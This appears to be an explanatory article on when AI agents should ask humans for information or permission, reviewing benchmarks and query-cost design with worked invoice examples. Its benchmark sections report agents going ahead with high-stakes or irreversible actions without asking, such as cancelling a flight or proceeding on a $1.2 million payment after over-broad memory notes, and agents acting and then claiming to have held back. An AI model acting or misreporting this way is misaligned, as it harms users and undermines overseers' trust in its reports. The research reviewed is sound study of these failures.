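An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

Two very different agents can have the same Ask-F1 because the score doesn't account for the cost of a question or a missed gap. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent has 90% recall and 30% precision, so on average it asks 12 questions and misses 0.4 gaps. Another has 30% recall and 90% precision, so it asks about 1.3 questions and misses 2.8 gaps. Both have an Ask-F1 of 45%. If a question costs 1 and a missed gap costs 10, the first agent is better, with a total cost of 16 compared with about 29. If a missed gap costs only 2, the second agent is better, with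 a total cost of about 7 compared with about 13.

### Results by model

Trinh and colleagues first tested four models in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In the instructions, they told each model that a knowledgeable human was available and that it should ask when it could not find something out itself. In the table, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

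| Model | Questions per task | Gaps resolved | Questions relevant | Ask-F1 | Passed with all answers given | Passed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
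| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The two GPT models asked too few questions to succeed. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task, but those tasks have four gaps on average, so it could have resolved only a quarter of the gaps even if every question had been relevant.

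Claude Opus 4.6 had a different problem on the software tasks, which averaged 3.6 gaps each. It asked 4.7 questions per task, but about 3.5 of them were irrelevant, and it missed 2.3 of the gaps. Raising the query cost would discourage both relevant and irrelevant questions, and lowering it would encourage both.

The pass rates look worse than the recall figures because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that resolved each of four gaps independently with probability 61% would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it would resolve all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 passed.

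Recall was lower on software tasks for the two models that asked most. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know a lot about general programming practice and fill gaps with common patterns, whereas an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts in *HiL-Bench*. The GPT models mostly reasoned from wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. The paper's summary highlights that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of one class of failures. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from 20 failures on database tasks in runs where Claude had no way to ask. When ask_human was available, Claude did the same in eight of another 20 failures (40%).

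Trinh and colleagues report results for newer models in a longer table. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the gaps in software tasks, while none of the four models above exceeded 37%. GPT-5.5 also passed 32% of those tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 35% of software gaps, the same as its predecessor.

Trinh and colleagues' public leaderboard of June 2026 ranks four models joint first across both kinds of task: Claude Opus 4.7 (28% of tasks passed), Claude Opus 4.6 (24%), GLM-5.1 (21%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (20%). The margins of error are about 5 points. GPT-5.5 is not on the leaderboard, but its 29% in the longer table would put it level with them. Neither list covers models released since June 2026, and such figures can go out of date quickly, as the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows.

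HiL-Bench gives good evidence of under-querying because an agent fails the task if it misses any necessary question, and it has no stated query cost. For the same reasons, the benchmark can't show whether an agent weighs costs sensibly. Every task has gaps, so the agent always needs to ask something. Missing any one gap fails the task, so the results also don't show whether agents neglect the questions that matter most.

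### Rewarding questions directly

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. The reward for an attempt was

reward = 0.3 × (questions that hit a gap) − 0.1 × (other questions) + (gaps found / all gaps)

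A question about a gap the agent had already resolved counted as an "other question", so the agent could not earn the 0.3 repeatedly. The formula also sets the last term to zero if the agent finds no gaps. This is meant to discourage silence, but the fraction would already be zero.

This reward strongly favours asking. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for coverage, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%, which is one useful question for every five or six irrelevant ones.

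Training improved both precision and recall. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The share of tasks passed also rose, although the published reward formula doesn't include a reward for finishing a task. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

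Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer supports this to some extent, since rules about database columns would be of little use in a code repository. But a general habit of asking more would also transfer, and it would improve results here because every training and test task had at least three gaps. Testing the model on tasks without gaps would help distinguish these explanations. CIGAsk, whose training included clear queries, still asked questions about 26% of them.

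### Instructions and coding products

Developers can also change how often an agent asks by changing its instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding products on HiL-Bench tasks, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Both products have built-in tools for asking the user questions, but the agents hardly used them with default settings. Codex asked roughly one question in every two attempts and passed 7% of tasks within three tries, while Claude Code passed 3%.

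The same models had passed 29% and 27% of HiL-Bench tasks in the original harness. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differ in many ways, but it suggests that the product around the model accounts for much of the failure to ask. Trinh, Luu and colleagues note that some products strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has finished planning and started work. This makes it hard or impossible for the agent to ask about gaps that become visible only during the work.

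They then added detailed guidance on asking, stronger system instructions and a custom ask_human tool. In one version, they told the agent that it must ask or fail the task, and that it must not treat hints in the existing code as answers.

| Product | Default settings | With the strong instruction to ask | Best result with any tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 7% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Code | 3% | 12% | 15% |

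Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt with this instruction, up from 0.5. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise many of the gaps, so its low rate of asking under the default settings was not mainly due to a lack of ability. The instruction led Claude Code to ask only 0.9 more questions per attempt. Trinh and colleagues suggest that Claude weighs even a strong instruction against its own belief that it can infer the answer. Removing Claude Code's permission to rely on the code raised its pass rate by 22%. This must be a relative gain, because its best pass rate was only 15%.

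The experiment shows that the same instruction can affect different agents very differently, so a developer has to measure its effect on the particular product. It can't establish that training fixed Claude's disposition more firmly than GPT-5.5's, because the two products differ in their built-in instructions and tools as well as their models.

A strong instruction to ask is also a crude substitute for a query cost. "You will fail if you do not ask" is true of every HiL-Bench task but false of most tasks with complete instructions, where an agent that believed the warning would interrupt its user unnecessarily. Every task in this comparison had gaps, so the comparison measured Codex's gain but not the harm from unnecessary questions.

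### Questions in ordinary use

Company data can show how often agents ask real users questions, but not how often they should have asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

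Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify vague requests, 12% to obtain credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

We would expect a rising rate of questions from an agent that asks when it is unsure. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. The data also leave out questions Claude should have asked but didn't. They are therefore compatible with the poor benchmark results, because an agent can ask more on hard tasks and still miss most of the gaps in them.

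Complexity also doesn't measure stakes, since rewriting a test suite may be complex but harmless, while deleting a customer's records takes one command. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that recognised these actions and asked before each one would make about one query per 125 actions. Asking before all of them or none of them would barely change an agent's overall rate of asking, so it is hard to tell from usage totals whether agents ask too rarely when mistakes are permanent.

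### Asking for permission

HiL-Bench covers only questions that an agent asks to get information, not questions it asks to get permission. An agent may know every relevant fact and still lack permission. For example, an agent told to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder may know which report the user means but still need to ask before deleting it permanently.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested both with 156 short scenarios, each proposing one action. Ten models chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students also answered, but they agreed only moderately with each other, so their majority view is a point of comparison rather than a set of correct answers.

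Models differed mainly in how often they went ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where most of the students would not have, compared with 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake more often, declining to act in 29% of the cases where the students would have gone ahead, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models' answers about a proposed action were a poor guide to their behaviour. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. All ten models ended their runs by asking the user less often than they had chosen to ask permission when judging the same scenarios. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The cause is unclear, because models carrying out the tasks also had to devise the action themselves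 and saw no mention of permission.

What the agent does after the user replies also depends on whether it asked only for permission or for information as well. Pochampally answered every question with a plain approval. After a simple request for permission, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. After questions that also raised timing, alternatives or missing information, it went ahead in only 65 of 107, since "yes" does not answer those questions.

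Models did much better when they had a written rule. Three of them averaged at least 97% accuracy on cases where a stated policy determined whether to act or ask. A developer who knows which actions need approval can therefore list them in a policy instead of relying on the model's judgement, at least in simple cases like these.

### Whether agents ask more when more is at stake

The ideal test would give an agent the same task twice, change only the harm a mistake would do, state a query cost, and let the agent act. None of the studies here does all this. DelegationBench comes closest, with 12 pairs of scenarios designed to differ only in stakes and 12 designed to differ only in whether the action can be undone. These comparisons come from the setting in which models judge a proposed action rather than take one.

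Higher stakes reduced how often models acted by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model, and irreversibility reduced it by 17 to 63 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, even though its rate of acting did not change on any of the 12 stakes pairs.

The figures for individual models are fragile. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs differed in more than the feature being tested, such as in whether the task could succeed. Excluding those pairs reduced the effect of stakes from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it to 76 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Only 11 pairs remain for stakes and reversibility together, and the scenarios for each feature come from only three families.

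A larger benchmark, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that agents are more careful when their actions change something. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask. When a reason was present, agents refused or asked in 63.0% of tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62.0% of tasks that only required a report. This is an indirect test of whether higher stakes make agents more careful, because the two groups contained different tasks and a wrong report can do far more harm than a trivial change.

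*AgentAbstain* also has a category of high-stakes actions. When a model completed the safe version of a task, it refused or asked on the paired high-stakes version 52% of the time, averaged over the 17 models. The average over all eight categories was 57%. Rates ranged from 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some agents raised a problem only after acting. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have refused or asked (115 cases), Liu and colleagues found that it took a critical action or delivered the requested report and then claimed to have held back. A benchmark that scored only the final message would count these cases as successes.

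Some agents seem to respond to whether an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests on 13 agents, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one condition, four of the agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, three did so by 29 to 38 points. Acting more often is reasonable when the action is reversible, because a mistake usually does less harm, but most of the 13 agents did not show increases of this size.

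Other experiments vary the query cost. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that it was working for a supervisor and should not guess, or that its user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed. The agent completed 65% of task checkpoints with the supervisor and 56% with the executive, but each question to the executive improved its results by roughly 40% more than each question to the supervisor, apparently because it saved its questions for when they were more useful. Describing the user as busy can thus act as a query cost, although it gives the agent no figure to compare with the harm from a mistake.

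A developer can also do that comparison outside the model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how likely each possible answer to a question was and how that answer would change their beliefs. Under their method, the model asks the question only if the value of information exceeds a stated query cost. In one experiment, a correct guess was worth 1 for naming an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. Over four kinds of task with different query costs, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This shows that current models can supply usable estimates for the optimal rule, but it doesn't show that they follow the rule by themselves.

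An agent that asks about serious matters may stop doing so after a user tells it to stop asking about trivial ones. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent faced a task with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run that included an unverified account.

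Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without the necessary question or check in fewer than 1% of these tasks. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes had about as strong an effect in everyday matters as in coding, although they all came from coding chores.

The user reasonably complained that a question about an old file was not worth the interruption. But the same interruption would be worthwhile if it prevented a 2% chance of losing $1.2 million, an expected loss of $24,000. By recording only "do not ask for confirmation", the agent turned a judgement about one low-stakes chore into a rule for every case. Liang and colleagues found that 93% of 599 such notes were broader than what the user had said.

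Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still went ahead in 10% to 60% of the high-stakes tasks when they had the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. The rate without memory isn't always low, either. When the task was to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of them harmful, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead without asking 33% of the time with no memory.

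## How to set a query cost

The agents that skipped the check on a $1.2 million payment had a note about avoiding interruptions, but no figures for the value of the expert's time or the harm from a mistake. A designer can supply both figures, but has to express them in the same units. Under the optimal rule, a system asks for help when the harm from a mistake, multiplied by how much asking reduces the probability of one, exceeds the query cost.

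### From minutes to a break-even error rate

Suppose a firm's agent pays supplier invoices and can ask an accountant about any of them. The accountant's time costs £36 an hour, or £0.60 a minute. A question takes five minutes of her time (two for the interruption and three for the answer), which costs £3. The invoice also waits half an hour on average, and the firm puts the cost of delay at £2 an hour, which adds £1. The query cost is therefore £4. It would be higher if the accountant's other work were worth more than her wage, or if she had many other questions to answer.

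The agent can still avoid part of this cost after it has asked. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates a fee for submitting a question, a fee for the answer and a cost for each period of waiting. While the human is unavailable, the agent should keep searching for the answer itself as long as one more search costs less than

(chance that the search succeeds) × (answer fee + expected cost of waiting)

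Finding the answer for an invoice in time would save £1.80 of the accountant's time and £1 of delay, so another search with a 10% chance of success is worth up to £0.28.

Next, the designer sorts the invoices into classes and estimates the cost of a mistake in each, including the cost of correcting it. If the average payment to an account with changed bank details is £50,000, and the firm recovers 60% of what it sends to the wrong account, a mistake in that class costs £20,000. The break-even error rate for each class is the accountant's own error rate, here 1%, plus the query cost divided by the cost of a mistake.

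| Class | Invoices per 1,000 | Cost of a mistake | Agent's error rate | Break-even error rate | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier | 900 | £50 | 2% | 9% | No |
| New supplier | 90 | £400 | 6% | 2% | Yes |
| Changed bank details | 10 | £20,000 | 3% | 1.02% | Yes |

For invoices with changed bank details, almost all of the break-even rate comes from the accountant's mistakes. When the agent asks about one of these invoices, the average cost is £204, of which £200 is harm from wrong answers. Adding a second accountant who caught half of those mistakes would cost about £4 more per invoice and save £100, so the firm would gain far more by improving the answers than by making them cheaper.

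A designer who can't put a price on mistakes can use another unit. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) measures everything in retries. After a failure, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question to a human costs 3. The human's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

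acting: 11 − 10p  asking: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should therefore ask when its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. This limit rises to 82% if a question costs 1 instead of 3, and falls to 24% if it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask. With perfect answers, the limit at a cost of 3 would be 70%.

### A price ten times too high or too low

The next table shows the effect on the firm if the designer sets the wrong query cost but the agent follows the resulting rule perfectly. The total loss uses the true query cost of £4.

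| Price used | Invoices the agent asks about | Accountant's time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.40 | All 1,000 | 83 hours | £6,810 |
| £4 | New suppliers and changed bank details (100) | 8.3 hours | £3,660 |
| £40 | Changed bank details only (10) | 50 minutes | £5,100 |

The low price does more damage here because there are so many routine invoices. At £0.40, the agent asks about regular suppliers because each question prevents £0.50 of expected harm, but each question actually costs £4. At £40, the agent stops asking about new suppliers, where each question would have prevented £20 of expected harm. It still asks about changed bank details, where each question prevents £400.

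Misjudging the cost of mistakes can lose more money than using either of these prices. If the designer used the correct price but assumed that every mistake costs £50, the break-even rate would be 9% for every class. The agent would never ask, and the total loss would be £9,060. A designer with limited time should therefore spend more of it estimating the cost of rare, serious mistakes than timing the accountant.

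### Checking how often the system asks

After training, the designer can compare how often the agent asks in each class with the rate implied by the break-even calculation. The implied rate can fall between 0% and 100%, because some cases within a class are harder than others. Suppose a labelled sample shows that the agent can sort 90 invoices from new suppliers into two groups. It gets 1% wrong in a group of 60 and 16% wrong in a group of 30, an average of 6%. Only the second group is above the 2% break-even rate, so the agent should ask about a third of invoices from new suppliers. This costs £480, including the expected cost of errors in the first group, compared with £720 for asking about all 90.

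An agent may ask less often than the target rate for several reasons. If it is confident in the cases it gets wrong, lowering the query cost will mostly add questions about other cases, so the designer needs better error estimates. If the agent estimates that it is likely to be wrong but still doesn't ask, the query cost may be too high, or training may have discouraged questions for one of the reasons described earlier. The designer should also check which invoices the agent asks about, since it could reach the target rate by asking about the easy ones.

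### Budgets and their shadow price

Instead of setting a price, the firm might give the agent a query budget, such as 50 questions per 1,000 invoices. Write *g*_i for the harm that a question about invoice *i* would prevent, and let *a*_i be 1 if the agent asks about that invoice and 0 if it doesn't. The agent should maximise the sum of *a*_i *g*_i while asking at most *B* questions. To find the best choice, subtract an imaginary price μ for each question over the budget, and add μ for each question left unused:

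Σ a_i g_i − μ (Σ a_i − B) = Σ a_i (g_i − μ) + μB

The last term doesn't depend on which invoices the agent asks about. For a given μ, the total is therefore highest if the agent asks whenever *g*_i is greater than μ, and it may either ask or not ask when the two are equal. If this rule uses exactly *B* questions, no other choice within the budget can prevent more harm. The μ that achieves this is the shadow price.

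Suppose again that invoices in the same class are alike. With a budget of 50 questions, the agent should ask about all 10 changed bank details and 40 of the new suppliers. The shadow price is £20, the harm prevented by one more question about a new supplier. A question actually costs £4, so the firm would gain £16 from each additional question and should raise the budget. With a budget of 100, any price between £0.50 and £20 leads to the same choices. That range includes the actual cost of £4, so 100 is the right budget.

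If training counts every mistake equally, the agent can use the same budget very differently. On average, a question prevents 0.05 mistakes for a new supplier, 0.02 for changed bank details and 0.01 for a regular supplier. The agent therefore uses all 50 questions on new suppliers and prevents 2.5 mistakes, compared with 2.2 under the right policy. Its error rate is lower and it stays within budget, but it never asks about the £50,000 payments.

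| Instrument | Questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Price of £4 per question | 100 | £3,660 |
| Budget of 50, mistakes weighted by their cost | 50 | £4,460 |
| Budget of 50, every mistake counted equally | 50 | £8,260 |
| One free question per invoice | 1,000 | £6,810 |

A hard budget protects the accountant's time, which a price can't guarantee. If the number of new suppliers doubled, an agent charged £4 per question would ask 190 questions instead of 100. But a budget can run out before an important case arrives. An agent that uses its 50 questions early in the month can't ask about changed bank details on the last day. To avoid this, it has to hold some questions back or have a separate reserve for severe cases.

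A free allowance has the opposite weakness. If the first question about each invoice is free, the agent gains by asking even when the answer prevents only £0.50 of harm. An allowance may still be useful early in training, because the agent can learn what questions achieve before a query cost discourages it from asking.

### What a price in training implies

ARIA, a system from Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, shows how a price that looks small can imply a very low value for the task. In it, a cheap language model, Gemini 3 Flash, does the work and can get advice from an expert, the stronger model Gemini 3.1 Pro. A separate controller decides when to ask. It sees how far the work has progressed, whether the last output contained an error, and whether the expert has already given advice. These signals have 24 possible combinations, and the controller learns the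 value of asking and of staying silent in each. The return for an attempt is

1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0, minus λ × (c̄ / Δ) × (number of consultations)

Here c̄ is the average cost of one consultation, and Δ is the average cost per task of consulting at every opportunity. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, c̄ was $0.049 and Δ was $0.166. With λ = 0.10, each consultation carries a penalty of 0.029 of a solved task. The penalty for consulting at every opportunity, which costs $0.166 per task, is a tenth of a solved task, so the designer in effect values a solved task at $1.66.

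Sowietzki and colleagues also tried higher prices. The implied values in the table are Δ divided by λ.

| λ | Implied value of a solved task | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1.66 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.35 | $0.48 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.50 | $0.33 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.35 saved $3.31 but left seven more of the 50 tasks unsolved. The saving was worthwhile only if a solved task was worth less than about 47 cents. The results for higher values of λ were based on attempts recorded at λ = 0.10, so a controller trained from the start at each value might have behaved differently.

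Even λ = 0.10 is probably too high for most real software work. If a repair were worth $50, the right query cost would be about a thirtieth of the one ARIA used. In another test, the cheap model consulted the expert at every opportunity, up to ten times per task, and solved about 55% of the tasks for roughly $28. Compared with ARIA, each additional solved task cost about $1.70, though ARIA's cap of four consultations per task may explain as much of the gap as its query cost does. On customer-service tasks, however, raising the cap from four to ten reduced the success rate.

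The timing of consultations also mattered. Consulting at random moments, an average of 2.5 times per task, solved only 28% of the software tasks, while ARIA solved 48% with 2.8 consultations per task. When the system's own coordinating model decided whether to consult, it did so only 0.4 times per task, mostly late in the work, and solved 29%. That model had no query cost, so removing the cost is not enough by itself to prevent under-querying.

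The cheap model may ignore the advice it gets. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on the software tasks. The break-even calculation should therefore use the error rate of the finished work after a query, which can be much higher than the expert's own error rate.

ARIA also doesn't ask for help in any situation it never encountered in training. On the customer-service tasks, a tool had reported an error in all of these situations. Rare situations can include the most serious ones, so not asking is a risky default when mistakes can do serious harm. Asking by default would add few queries if these situations are rare, and the answers would show whether asking was necessary.

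### Allowances for a household robot

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests an allowance of free questions on a simulated household robot. The robot receives a vague request, such as a request for "the cup" when the house contains several, and can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size and location. The expert is a language model playing the user. If a task needs at least *K* questions, the robot may ask *K*, *K* + 1, *K* + 2 or *K* + 4 without penalty, depending on the version. Each further question reduces its reward by 0.05, while finishing the task earns 10.

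A larger allowance raised the success rate but also led to more questions relative to the number needed. The penalty for exceeding the allowance was too small to act as a firm limit. Ignoring the smaller rewards for useful questions and for progress, an extra question offsets its penalty if it raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. In the main experiment, with the default allowance of *K*, the robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in unfamiliar homes and succeeded 90% of the time.

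The questions were essential to this success. When Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a robot that couldn't ask, it succeeded 34% of the time, slightly less often than a program that chose one of the candidate objects at random. They let another robot ask questions but rewarded it only for finishing the task, with a small penalty for each step. It never asked a question and never succeeded. An allowance permits questions, but the successful robot also needed rewards that taught it which ones to ask.

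The designers could set the allowance at *K* because the simulator recorded which object the user wanted and what else was in the house. A real household has no such record, and a fixed allowance of two questions would be too large for some requests and too small for others.

### A price the agent can read

The designer can also state the query cost in the agent's input, so that one trained system can serve users who put different values on their time. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, did this with Gemma 2 9B, a small language model that answers ambiguous questions. It can guess what the user means, list answers for several meanings or ask for clarification. A second copy of the model plays the user and serves as the expert. The reward is

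accuracy (0 to 100) − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the answer)

The assistant sees both α and β before it responds. Leaving answer length aside, it should ask a question when doing so would raise its expected accuracy by more than α points. During training, the system runs many conversations at each pair of costs, finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trains the assistant on the best examples of that sequence. Averaging the rewards keeps the assistant from learning to guess just because one guess was lucky.

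The table shows how often the trained assistant and two of Google's larger models asked for clarification on AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions. The larger models worked from written instructions alone.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the query cost rose. The trained assistant asked less, and also adjusted sensibly to costs between those it had seen in training. But a sensible overall asking rate can hide many wrong decisions on individual questions. Berant and colleagues found that, in cases where raising α from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the trained assistant asked, it made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC, the set of financial questions described earlier.

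A query cost that the agent can read as an input could also carry information about stakes, although this experiment did not vary them. If the firm's agent had such an input, the designer could divide the £4 query cost by the cost of a mistake and express the result in accuracy points. The result would be 8 points for a regular supplier, 1 point for a new supplier and 0.02 points for changed bank details. It is lower where the stakes are higher because the same £4 is divided by a larger cost.

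Dividing the price by the stakes works only if the agent can tell the classes apart, from either the invoice or the price itself. If it can't, it has to treat all invoices alike. It then never asks, because asking prevents 1.4 mistakes per 100 invoices, or 1.4 points, and the average price is 7.3 points. Multiplying each mistake by its cost and keeping the price at £4 instead makes this agent always ask, because asking prevents an average of £6.25 of harm per invoice. Its total loss falls from £9,060 to £6,810.

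### Charging in training or at deployment

Designers can train a classifier with the query cost set to zero and apply the actual cost afterwards, as in threshold correction. It is less clear whether this suits language-model agents, because they have to learn how to word a question, when to ask it and how to use the answer.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) argue for estimating uncertainty separately from deciding what to do. Their agents query tools instead of humans. They first tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can open a box, which shrinks the prize by a known factor, or commit to one. It followed the optimal policy in 94% of cases when it was given the probability for each box and could reason before acting, compared with 23% without the probabilities.

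Real tasks don't come with such probabilities, so the designer has to estimate them. For trivia questions, the method takes the model's stated confidence and corrects it using questions with known answers. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. With the corrected figure in its instructions, the model made better decisions about when to search, and its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. Always searching earned 0.213 and never searching earned 0.226.

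Another experiment suggests that including a query cost in the training reward may not teach an agent to adapt to that cost. The agent had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could run a test to discover one feature of the format, or run its program straight away. Each action reduced the final reward by a stated factor. After reinforcement learning on this reward, the agent always ran a test before its program, even when running the program reduced the reward less. A version that also received estimated probabilities for each format adapted to the costs. Its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 compared with 0.259, but the agent without the estimates had learned to query too often.

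These query costs multiply the reward, so a query carries no penalty if the task fails. With a factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for success, a query lowers the expected reward by 0.08 on a task with an 80% chance of success after the query, and by 0.01 on a task with a 10% chance. Five minutes of an accountant's time costs the same in both cases, so a designer should subtract the cost of human time from the reward.

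*Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) avoids a per-query cost for a different reason. Its goal is for a small language model to perform as well as possible within an average budget for consulting a larger model, which serves as the expert. Training with a shadow price, the standard approach, may be unstable because the small model would have to learn when to ask and how to word its queries at the same time. The value of a query depends on how well the model words it, and the best wording depends on when the model asks.

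Kim and colleagues use separate training stages for deciding when to ask an expert for help and for writing the question. The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, first attempts each problem 16 times alone. Problems it solves at most 12 times count as needing help, and the model earns a reward for asking about these problems and not about the others. A second model then learns to write questions that the expert can answer within a length limit. Finally, the small model learns to use the answers. This last stage keeps the reward for asking selectively, because rewarding only correct answers can lead the model to ask too often.

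After the first stage, the model asked on about 20% of problems in an easier mathematics set and 85% in a much harder one. Before training, it had tended to ask less often on harder problems. The cutoff still implies a query cost, because asking whenever the error rate is at least 25% is optimal if the expert is always right and a query costs a quarter as much as an error. The labels also don't account for the expert's ability, so the model learns to ask about problems that the expert can't solve either.

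The main argument for applying a query cost during training is that a threshold needs a good estimate of the agent's error rate, which language models often lack. ARIA's controller doesn't need that estimate, because it learns from outcomes how much advice helps in each situation, including the effect on later steps. A query cost also gives an agent a reason to combine two questions into one or to check the records first. Trinh and colleagues' reward for useful questions also encourages a silent agent to ask, but a useful answer to a trivial question can still be worth less than the expert's time.

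As with classifiers, a threshold set at deployment is easier to correct than a query cost applied during training. The designer can also inspect the stakes for each class, whereas a query cost in training may affect the agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to see. These advantages are greatest when the agent makes one decision per case and the designer has enough labelled cases to estimate its error rates.

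For longer tasks, designers can combine the two approaches. Berant and colleagues included a query cost in training but left it adjustable, and the best agent in the file-reading experiment had both a query cost and explicit probabilities. ARIA applies the query cost only to its controller, so a designer can change the cost by recalculating the controller's values from recorded attempts, without changing either language model. None of these experiments used human experts, so designers still have to measure how long people take to answer and how often they are wrong.

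## When many queries compete for one human

The earlier estimate of £4 per query is based on an invoice waiting half an hour for the accountant's answer, which is realistic only when she has few questions to answer. When several agents ask her at once, each question also delays the ones behind it, and an agent that considers only its own invoice ignores that delay.

Suppose questions arrive at random and take the accountant five minutes each on average, so she can answer at most 12 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, if *n* questions arrive per hour, the average time from question to answer is 1/(12 − *n*) hours. Each additional question also adds a total of *n*/(12 − *n*)² hours to the waiting time of the others. In the table, waiting costs £2 an hour and the accountant's time costs £3 per question, as before.

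| Questions per hour | Wait for the answer | Extra waiting for other questions | Full query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | £3.67 |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 1 hour | £5.67 |
| 11 | 1 hour | 11 hours | £27.00 |

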